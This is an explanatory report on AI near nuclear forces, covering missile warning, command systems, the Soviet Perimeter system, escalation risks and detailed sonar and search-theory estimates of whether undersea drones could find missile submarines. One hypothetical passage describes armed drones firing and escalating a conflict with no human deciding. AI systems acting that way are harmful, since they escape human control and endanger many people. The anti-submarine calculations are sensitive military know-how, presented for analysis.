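# Autonomous AI near nuclear forces: undersea drones, missile warning, cyber operations and the risk of escalation

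## How do nuclear forces work, and where is AI already used around them?

A state's nuclear forces consist of its warheads, the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them, and the command system through which its leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Nine states have such forces. Several are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to military systems that work close to nuclear weapons without launching them. AI here means software that learns from data to recognise patterns, make predictions or plan. Undersea drones, or uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), are controlled remotely or by their own software and can search for submarines. Other programs detect missile launches in sensor data and direct interceptors, or attack or defend computer networks. A rival may see any of these systems as a threat to its own nuclear weapons, and in a crisis that fear can push its government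 to act early.

Much of the subject is secret, and the evidence is uneven. Analysts use official statements, engineering papers and product advertisements to infer what a military has probably built. The press often later reports these inferences as fact, so it helps to track where each claim started.

The usual reference for the size of nuclear forces is the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that works from open sources. The press release for the latest edition, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. The estimates by country also come from SIPRI (2026).

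| State | Warheads in the military stockpile | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

Deployed warheads are either on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are kept on high alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of those belong to Russia or the United States.

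### Second strike and the missile submarine

To deter a nuclear attack, a state has to convince a potential attacker that enough of its own weapons would survive to hit back. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. An arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one attack is a weak deterrent, however large it is. It also tempts the enemy to strike first and the owner to fire before its weapons are destroyed.

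States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. A missile silo is a hardened shaft that can withstand all but a close hit, but it cannot move, and any imaging satellite can find it. A launcher on a truck can hide in forests or tunnels. Bombers can take off within minutes if their crews are ready, though an enemy knows where their bases are. A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered boat that carries long-range ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads and hides underwater. Its reactor lets it stay under for months, seawater blocks light and radar, and a quiet boat is hard to find in a very large patrol area. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that submerged missile submarines and mobile launchers are the parts of a second-strike force most likely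 to survive. AI that could reliably locate them would therefore weaken a state's confidence in retaliation and strengthen the case for striking first.

Countries differ widely in how much their nuclear forces rely on submarines. Britain currently puts all its warheads on four boats and keeps at least one at sea at all times. France also keeps a boat on patrol, but it has nuclear-armed aircraft too. The United States has fourteen boats, as well as missiles in silos and bombers. India may have begun to send a small number of warheads to sea on one submarine that patrols occasionally, according to the SIPRI estimate in The News International's *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026).

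Each additional submarine on patrol makes it harder for an enemy to find the whole force at sea. Suppose an enemy has an even chance of locating any one boat at the moment of attack, independently of the others. The chance of finding every boat at sea is then 50 per cent if one is on patrol, but only about 0.4 per cent (0.5 to the eighth power) if eight are. The assumption of independence is weak, because a new sensor or a better algorithm that works against one boat will probably work against others of the same class, which would reduce the protection that comes from numbers.

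Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that detection can be far from perfect and still cause trouble, because AI can upset the balance between major powers merely by weakening the credibility of retaliation (summarised in Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). Leaders who doubt their second strike come under pressure to launch first, or they build more dangerous weapons to compensate. Chen and Zhu saw remedies, such as harder silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors, but conceded that some of these would deepen the mistrust. Their worry has particular weight in China and India, which have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and so have only a second strike to deter with. India's pledge makes an exception for answering a major biological or chemical attack.

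### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. US doctrine divides this work into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

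In the United States, the path from sensor to launch runs roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, usually within a minute or so. Computers estimate its type and course, and officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real. Ground radars add a second view once the missile has climbed above their horizon. If the warning holds, officers set up an emergency conference in which military commanders describe the options to the president. The president chooses one and proves his identity with a code. A command centre then transmits a short encrypted order, and the missile crews check it and fire. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches.

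The times are short, although the usual figures are analysts' estimates that no government vouches for. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes or less, and one between India and Pakistan could arrive in under ten. Detection, assessment and the conference take several minutes, and the order and the launch take several more. That leaves an American president perhaps ten minutes to decide for the longest flights and hardly any for the shortest.

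This time pressure comes mainly from launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This saves silo missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but the leader has to act on sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A state that could still retaliate from submarines after being hit can wait for proof that the attack is real. According to Shanahan, launch on warning may leave leaders only minutes to decide, while in other scenarios they would have days or weeks.

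Countries differ in who can authorise nuclear use. In the United States, the president alone can do so, on the advice of military and civilian officials. Under Indian policy, as officially summarised in 2003, only a Political Council under the prime minister has that power. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its decisions. China has published principles but few details. For China, Saalman relies on a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body. According to that study, nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the top command of the armed forces. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands.

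Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut its decision process in this sequence from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their claim became widely known through a New York Times investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies, which La Nouvelle Tribune summarised in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). It is a forecast by outsiders about a rival's secret system, and no American source confirms the figure. Software that finished its assessment in 90 seconds could give a president more time to think, but some Chinese analysts appear to fear that Washington would use the speed to launch sooner.

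### Entanglement, and four ways for a conflict to grow

Most of the systems around nuclear weapons also serve non-nuclear purposes. Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share sensors, communication links, bases or vehicles, so an attack on one affects the other. B-52 bombers and China's DF-26 missiles can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and nobody can tell from a distance which kind is on board. The physicist James Acton has argued that shared command systems pose the same danger.

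During a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. If Pakistan had read the strikes as an attempt to disarm it and responded with a nuclear alert or worse, that would have been inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but provokes a reaction because it did not expect the other to see the act as so serious.

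Deliberate escalation is simpler, since a government raises the stakes intentionally. In November 2024 Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried a conventional payload but can also carry nuclear warheads. Vladimir Putin presented the launch as a response to Ukrainian strikes with American and British missiles.

Accidental escalation starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In March 2022 India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake during maintenance. It crashed without killing anyone, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. If it had, a launch that neither government ordered would have led to an exchange of fire.

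The remaining kind, autonomous escalation, occurs when machines escalate a conflict without a human deciding to do so. No public record shows a case between nuclear-armed states, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an armed undersea drone guarding a submarine base classifies an approaching vehicle as hostile and fires. The other side's automated defences locate the source and fire back, and both headquarters learn of the exchange only after it is over. This differs from an accident in the usual sense because each machine may have followed its instructions exactly.

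### Degrees of human control

Military writers classify human control by a person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a machine acts only once a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. A warship's close-in gun works this way in automatic mode, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, India defined this last category, full autonomy, as a weapon identifying, selecting and engaging a target with no human taking part.

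The labels describe procedure, and following the procedure doesn't guarantee human control. An officer who has ninety seconds to confirm a computer's assessment, and who has seen it be right a thousand times, is in the loop but doesn't control very much. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias", and Shanahan expects the stress and ambiguity of a crisis to make it worse. He also warns that AI in an ordinary intelligence network can shape a leader's picture of events without the leader knowing that AI was involved, a problem the loop labels don't cover.

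The United States describes human control differently for conventional and nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft it as a Pentagon official, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop" because the word suggests that someone supervises a weapon continuously until impact, which is often impossible. For nuclear weapons, official statements do promise a human in the loop. Saalman points out that systems with both conventional and nuclear roles don't fit neatly under either standard. A bomber on a conventional mission comes under the looser rule, but an adversary who sees it approach may have to plan for a nuclear mission. Several governments have declared that humans must control nuclear decisions, but SIPRI notes in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance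 at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not agreed on what such control means or how to put it into practice.

### AI around nuclear forces, state by state

Most of the documented AI is in nuclear-related systems rather than nuclear systems themselves. Nuclear systems are the warheads, the vehicles that deliver them and the command network. Nuclear-related systems do other work but could reveal, disturb or damage nuclear forces. They include reconnaissance satellites, drones, network defences and aircraft that fly alongside nuclear bombers.

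The general assessment in 2026 is that AI does background work in nuclear command. The News International, reporting on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, said AI appears to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, and does not extend to launch or targeting decisions. That wording is the newspaper's, and SIPRI's own press release on the yearbook does not mention the matter. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. Because these programmes are so secret, the absence of evidence is only a limited guide to what states intend.

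**United States.** The United States has by far the fullest public record, because officials testify to Congress and agencies publish their plans. The clearest official example of AI use is in maintaining the warheads. In a strategy published in March 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the stockpile, described using machine learning to speed up design and simulation, help inspect and certify parts, and monitor ageing weapons. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models for work that included nuclear weapons security. The announcement covered only access, so it doesn't show how the scientists have since used the models.

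There is less evidence of AI in the delivery vehicles. The Air Force has announced plans to fit B-52 bombers with modular pods whose sensors use AI, and it has tried out drones that scan the aircraft's surface for maintenance. Saalman infers that the B-2 bomber probably has similar aids because it needs similar capabilities, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. She found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile. The silo-based Minuteman III's sophisticated guidance system does not learn or adapt.

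The command network is the sensitive part. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of opportunities to bring it into the architecture of nuclear systems. This was an ambition, and a little over a year later the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was putting its effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also mention continuing progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. This fits with Shanahan's finding only if software that guards the network is treated as separate from software that advises on a launch. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a program that defends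 a network can also block or delay what passes through it.

The United States has gone much further with AI outside its nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp report that the military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental drone, has flown under the control of AI software in formation with the F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. The software company C3 AI advertises that the F-35 programme has chosen its product to predict maintenance needs, and some F-35s have a nuclear role. These uses don't change nuclear launch procedures, but they affect what commanders know and which aircraft are ready. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, made the same distinction, saying that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI but that AI will now shape everything that informs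 them.

**China.** Official Chinese documents give almost no detail about AI in nuclear forces. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government listed strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force. It separately called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without naming nuclear ones.

Procurement records are more informative. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese military contracts from 2020, and Saalman draws heavily on their work. That year the Strategic Support Force, then the branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, reportedly ordered an AI platform for detecting cyber threats and, separately, autonomous underwater vehicles from Xi'an Tianhe Defense Technology. Other contracts covered image analysis for satellites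 and control software for drone swarms. The contracts show what the military wanted and paid for, but not whether the products work or ever reached a nuclear unit.

Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, manoeuvring warheads that fly lower than ballistic ones. According to press accounts, the Jilin-1 observation satellite identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another Chinese satellite with AI on board tracked the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in 2022. A carrier is more than 300 metres long and sails on the surface, so tracking one is little evidence that a satellite could find camouflaged mobile missile launchers and no evidence that it could find submarines.

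The claims about Chinese nuclear weapons themselves are mostly inference, and Saalman presents them as possibilities. She writes that AI would improve the DF-26's ability to hit moving ships, that the DF-27 is a prime candidate for AI, and that the H-6N and H-20 bombers may have automated decision aids. China's submarine missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, do not appear in the Chinese discussions of AI that she surveyed.

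**India.** Indian officials talk freely about military AI but avoid discussing its connection to nuclear weapons. A July 2022 defence ministry report lists many defence uses of AI and does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have declined to talk to Saalman about the connection.

India's best-sourced use of AI around its nuclear forces is in missile production. In February 2025 the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory said his laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi families. India's French-built Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, can use a Thales targeting pod with an AI processor. Trade reports say the pod processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models, a figure that comes from the industry. Saalman reports a belief that AI is being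 added to the software that manages propulsion, power and damage control on new Indian warships, including nuclear vessels. Indian firms and state shipyards are also developing undersea drones, some of which could watch foreign submarines, though the government has described no nuclear mission for them.

**United Kingdom, France, Pakistan and Russia.** Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 statement on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, but it does not mention AI. Neither Britain nor France has published anything on AI in its nuclear command comparable to American testimony, so their likely uses have to be inferred from their equipment. Thales sells its AI pod for the Rafale, which carries France's air-launched nuclear missile. SIPRI reports that Britain plans to buy twelve nuclear-capable F-35As, which would presumably use whatever maintenance software the F-35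 programme adopts. These inferences concern only aircraft and don't show how either country might use AI on the submarines that both mainly rely on.

For Pakistan, there is little evidence even for this kind of deduction. The News International describes established land and air forces and a sea-based force still in development and testing, but does not mention AI in any of them. The lack of published information is weak evidence that Pakistan has no such programme, especially when a rival is investing in one.

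Russia is the most serious gap in public knowledge, since it holds the world's largest nuclear stockpile. Its recent weapons are well known in outline, including Poseidon, an undersea drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Outsiders cannot establish from open sources how far Russia has brought modern AI into its warning or command systems. The system that commentators cite most often on this subject dates from the 1980s.

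### Perimeter

In 1985 the Soviet Union put Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, on duty. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership in Moscow and cut its communications. The best-known account in English is *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired missile forces colonel who had worked on the system.

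In Hoffman's account, someone at the top of the command activates the system during a crisis, which amounts to advance, conditional permission to launch. The system then checks whether its links to the leadership still work, and sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shock and radiation. If explosions have occurred and the links are dead, the power to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these missiles fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

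As described, the machine automatically monitors for signs of an attack, checks whether the conditions are met and transmits the order. Humans perform the other two steps, activating the system at the start and making the decision in the bunker. The design does not require AI in the modern sense, because a fixed list of conditions would be enough.

The witnesses disagree about the second human step. In the early 1990s John Hines, a researcher for an American defence contractor, interviewed Soviet officers and weapon designers. Some described a version in which the sensors alone would trigger the command missiles. Others said the leadership had considered such a design and rejected it. Hoffman sides with the second group. All of this rests on the recollections of a few retired men who had seen different parts of a secret programme.

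The evidence about Perimeter today is even weaker. In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Russia has published no technical description of the current system. Russian officials have a reason to stay vague, since an enemy who believes retaliation would be automatic may be more cautious. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Donald Trump.

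Yarynich argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument is sound if the sensors and communication checks work correctly in the middle of a war and the officers in the bunker are free to refuse, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether either condition holds.

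## Can undersea drones find and follow missile submarines?

A missile submarine survives by hiding, and for decades the best way to find one has been with an attack submarine, a quiet, nuclear-powered boat armed with torpedoes. Attack submarines are scarce. The United States had 96 of them in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). One that spends a war following a single missile submarine can't also protect aircraft carriers or sink an invasion fleet. Undersea drones appeal to navies because they could make up for the shortage more cheaply and without risking a crew.

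Hunting a submarine takes five steps. Searchers move sensors through an area until a sensor comes within range of one. Software or an operator then has to notice the signal in the background noise (detection), work out what is making it (classification) and keep an up-to-date estimate of the submarine's position, perhaps for weeks (tracking). A weapon can get close enough to attack only after these four steps. If the hunters lose contact, they usually have to search again.

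AI can help at each step. Planning software can send drones where an encounter is most likely. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, can pick out faint sounds that older methods miss. With enough recordings to learn from, they can also tell a submarine from a trawler or a whale. In tracking, AI can combine reports from many sensors into one picture. In an attack, it could guide the weapon or the drone that carries it. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, plans to use AI on the P-8A patrol plane to process the large amounts of data from sonar buoys that the plane drops into the sea.

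### What passive sonar can hear

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radar does. Passive sonar consists of underwater microphones, called hydrophones, that listen without making any sound themselves. Engineers work out whether they will hear a submarine with the passive sonar equation, given here in its usual textbook form:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

- SL, the source level, is the strength of the submarine's own sound, referred to a distance of one metre.
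- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise from ships, waves and animals at the hydrophones.
- AG, the array gain, is the advantage that comes from combining many hydrophones to favour sound from one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the ratio of signal to noise that the listener needs in order to report a contact with an acceptable rate of errors.
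- SE, the signal excess, is the margin left over. At zero, the chance of detection is usually set at one half.

All the terms are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB more means ten times the power. With illustrative values of 120 dB for the source level, 70 for noise, 15 for array gain and 5 for the threshold, the listener can detect the submarine as long as its sound loses no more than 60 dB on the way. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, so the detection range is 1,000 metres. If the submarine is 10 dB quieter, the range falls to about 320 metres. Software that improves detection by 3 dB then increases it to only about 450 metres.

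Listening for longer also lowers the threshold, but a simple detector that adds up sound energy needs 100 times as long to recover the full 10 dB. If it started at two minutes, it would need more than three hours, in which a submarine moving at 9 km/h travels 30 kilometres. A larger array could also gain 10 dB, but it would need about ten times as many hydrophones, and a small drone has no room for them. Stefanick adds that random changes in how sound travels through the ocean limit the gain from either method. He also notes that published neural-network detectors still get worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

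Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they can be hard to detect even at close range. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided underwater in the Atlantic.

Ocean conditions often affect detection more than the submarine's design does. Noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines, a small change of direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Noise in the Barents Sea north of Russia has been rising by about 10 dB a decade as shipping increases. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming shortens detection ranges in most of the areas studied. A neural network trained on recordings from one place and season may therefore do badly in another. Stefanick found no comprehensive analysis of how reliable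 such methods are.

In 2021, Chinese naval researchers published estimates of how far away American listening systems could detect a submarine near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. They compared an array towed by a ship with a large array of the kind the United States lays on the seabed. Broadband processing detects sound across a wide range of frequencies, while narrowband processing detects the steady tones of machinery. Stefanick reproduces their results.

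| System and method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed array, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol has no need to move fast, so the slow column applies. A drone's hydrophones would be more like the towed array than the seabed array, but would probably perform worse than the towed array because a drone is smaller and its motor makes noise next to the sensors.

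### Active sonar, magnetism and satellites

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, because the sound weakens further on the way back. An attack submarine that used active sonar would therefore reveal itself, a risk that a drone's owner may accept. Rubin, a Russian design bureau, advertises that its Surrogat drone can use active sonar because it is small, agile and therefore hard to hit.

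A multistatic sonar has its loud transmitter and silent receivers in different places, so a submarine that hears the pulse doesn't learn where the receivers are. Stefanick thinks fields of these sonars, perhaps combined with magnetic sensors, will be the most cost-effective way to find submarines over the next 20 years. But such fields need many units. One set of measurements in the Yellow Sea gave a 10 kHz sonar a range of only 3.5 to 5 km, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. Submarines can also have coatings that absorb the pulse, and they can turn away when they hear it.

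A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing sensors can detect this from about one kilometre away. Some people claim a range of 6 km for new quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at six times the range takes a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also pick up many more things that aren't submarines. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, told a US congressional commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. He said that tracking submarines this way would take a huge network of sensors, even in an area such as the Taiwan Strait. A developer of machine-learning software for magnetic signals told AFCEA, an American association for military electronics, that distinguishing a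 submarine from other objects is very difficult in practice and that navies have used magnetic sensors less over time.

Satellites can detect a submarine in port or on the surface, and radar can sometimes detect the wake of one moving fast at shallow depth. Neither method works against a missile submarine on patrol, which stays submerged and avoids moving fast near the surface. Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of the water but not cloud, which covers between half and four fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

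The debate about "transparent oceans", meaning seas in which submarines can no longer hide, is mostly about four technologies: quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez (2026) examined them in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, a study in International Security. He concluded that only AI used to process passive sonar data could improve detection, and he calls that advance evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

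The sonar equation makes that judgement plausible. Software can lower the detection threshold and somewhat improve an array's performance, but it can't change the submarine's quietness, its distance or the background noise. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Sanchez finds no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable now, which leaves open how safe a noisier fleet is.

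### How many drones would a search take?

The standard model of a random search gives the chance P that at least one searcher detects a particular submarine:

P = 1 − exp(−2RvTN/A)

R is the distance at which a drone detects a submarine, v is the drone's speed, T is how long the search lasts, N is the number of drones and A is the search area. A moving drone sweeps a strip 2R wide, so the drones together sweep a total area of 2RvTN. When this total equals A, P is about 63 per cent. P is below 100 per cent because the strips overlap and the submarine may move into water that the drones have already covered.

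The following figures are for a hypothetical drone. With a detection radius of 5 km and a speed of 5 km/h, it sweeps 1,200 km² a day. The larger area in the table is on the scale of an ocean patrol area, and the smaller one could be part of a coastal sea.

| Search area | Drones for 63% in one day | Drones for 95% in one day | Drones for 63% if the radius is 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km² | about 8,300 | about 25,000 | about 42,000 |
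| 500,000 km² | about 420 | about 1,250 | about 2,100 |

The model assumes that every drone detects every submarine within its radius and none outside it, that there are no false contacts, that all the drones work all the time, and that the owner knows which area to search. Each of these assumptions makes the search look easier than it would be. Real fleets would need many more drones to cover for those in repair or travelling to and from port, and a submarine that hears a drone coming can move aside. However, the formula makes the search look harder by ignoring the submarine's own movement, which brings it into contact with more drones. Including that movement would roughly halve the number of drones needed for a boat moving at 9 km/h in random directions.

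Searching for longer also reduces the number of drones needed. Over 30 days, 14 drones would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine in the smaller area. But an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to know where every submarine is at the same moment, and a contact from three weeks ago doesn't show where a submarine is now.

Stefanick works through a similar example in which ten attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million km² of protected water. The attack submarines travel at 10 km/h and can detect a missile submarine up to 10 km away. He gives them several advantages, including knowledge of which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in and no resistance. Even so, they need about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding any given missile submarine. Their chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent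 after 180 days.

The formula also shows how much an incremental improvement in software would help. A gain of 3 dB extends the range by about 40 per cent under the simple spreading rule, which cuts the number of drones needed from 8,300 to about 5,900. No navy is close enough to being able to search the ocean for that reduction to make much difference.

False contacts make the task harder than the formula implies. A sonar processor tests its data for a signal thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million tests an hour, an error rate of one in a million still produces 24 false contacts a day from each drone. If better software reduced this to one a day, the 8,300 drones would still report 8,300 false contacts a day while finding about five of the eight submarines at sea. People or machines have to check these contacts, and a searcher that meets one for every hour of searching and spends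 two hours checking it is searching only a third of the time. Operators can reduce false contacts by raising the detection threshold, but this shortens detection range.

An enemy can add false contacts, for instance with a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine. According to Stefanick, theoretical work shows that above a certain density of false contacts, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power, because it joins false contacts into tracks that look just like real ones. AI may raise that limit by classifying contacts better, but it can also help the enemy make more convincing decoys.

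### Keeping contact

A drone that has found a submarine has to stay with it. Passive sonar gives the submarine's direction but no reliable distance, and a slow boat nearby can produce the same series of directions as a fast one farther off. The drone can tell them apart by changing course and comparing the results, so it needs to be more agile than its target and at least as fast. American attack submarines managed to follow noisy Soviet boats in the Cold War. Stefanick doubts that drones could follow modern submarines for long, since several drones working together would have to communicate and might give themselves away.

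An undersea drone uses up its energy quickly at high speed. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy in China calculated how far a large American drone could travel with a better power source than it has. At 19 km/h it would run for 560 km, or a little over a day. At 9.3 km/h it would reach about 2,780 km, or twelve and a half days. Following a submarine through a 60-day patrol at the slower speed would take five such drones, one after another.

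Each replacement has to be nearby when the last drone runs low on power, and nobody knows in advance where the submarine will be. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal each other over 10 km, a relay across 10 million km² would need about 100,000 of them waiting on a grid. He considers 10 km generous, because a signal loud enough to carry that far might alert the submarine. The estimate is for a trail that stays secret and entirely underwater. A drone could instead surface and call in an aircraft by satellite. This would take far fewer machines, but the drone might lose the submarine in the process.

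Larger drones can go much farther. Horowitz lists a claimed range of 18,500 km for China's biggest designs, which are about 40 metres long. Stefanick objects that long-range drones depend on diesel engines, which other vessels can hear, and that a drone with a quiet nuclear reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine but be less capable.

Once a pursuer loses contact with a submarine, the area to search grows quickly. At 9 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 9,000 km² after six hours and nearly 150,000 km² after a day.

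### Why home waters favour the defender

Cote (2019), another specialist in undersea warfare, argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines patrol largely on their own and depend on making any search impractical, with tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea now and probably for at least the next 20 years.

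Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly stay closer to home. American allies have territory near their ports and can watch the submarines leave, so the two navies keep them in defended areas called bastions. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. Stefanick puts each country's patrol areas at very roughly 3 million km². Longer-range missiles make it easier for the submarines to stay there. Erickson (2026), citing the Pentagon, gives China's JL-3 submarine missile a range of about 10,000 km, enough to reach large parts of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas.

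A bastion is easier to search than an ocean, but an intruder is also easier to find there. The defender can use active sonar freely, recharge drones at seabed stations and connect sensors to the shore by cable. Its aircraft can investigate a contact at once, while the intruder has to stay silent. The defender's software also has an advantage, because fixed sensors collect years of recordings and the navy knows which of its own vessels made which sound. Few navies could gather such data in an enemy's home waters.

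Stefanick treats this as two competing searches, with the intruder looking for missile submarines and the defender's sensors looking for the intruder. If the sensors meet intruders at three times the rate at which intruders meet submarines, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection, and adding sensors raises that chance. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower through a field of friendly sensors, a practice Cold War analysts called delousing. Russian and Chinese sources describe using drones as decoys or escorts for missile submarines. Stefanick thinks that, for similar spending, China could probably keep far more drones guarding its submarines than the United States and its allies could keep hunting them.

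His argument depends on the defender controlling the air and the surface. If a war destroyed China's coastal radars and air bases, patrol aircraft could rejoin the search and China would lose much of its home advantage. He also expects Chinese submarines to get quieter, but analysts disagree about this. A Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed that the Type 094 missile submarine was as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class attack submarine, but US naval intelligence figures from 2009 suggest that it was noisier. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes steady improvements in Chinese attack submarines, including machinery that is probably mounted on airbags to isolate its vibration. *China's deep difficulty* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, rejects the view that Chinese submarines are about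 to become quieter than American ones.

### The case for a searchable sea

China has the most ambitious known programme for searching the sea. It calls it Transparent Ocean, and Horowitz describes five layers:

1. Listening arrays and observatories on the seabed, connected by cables, form the backbone.
2. Buoys relay data and can switch between satellite, cellular and acoustic links.
3. Ships, drones and aircraft watch from the surface and the air.
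4. Satellites observe the ocean from space.
5. AI software, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain", combines all the data.

The military aim is to build what planners call a kill web, a network that can reroute targeting data when an enemy destroys part of it. Asia Times, a regional news site, reports that undersea docking hubs would let drones recharge without surfacing. Horowitz expects the system to threaten American undersea superiority over time, but says its sensors and software are still in research and prototyping. He also thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a truly transparent ocean unlikely.

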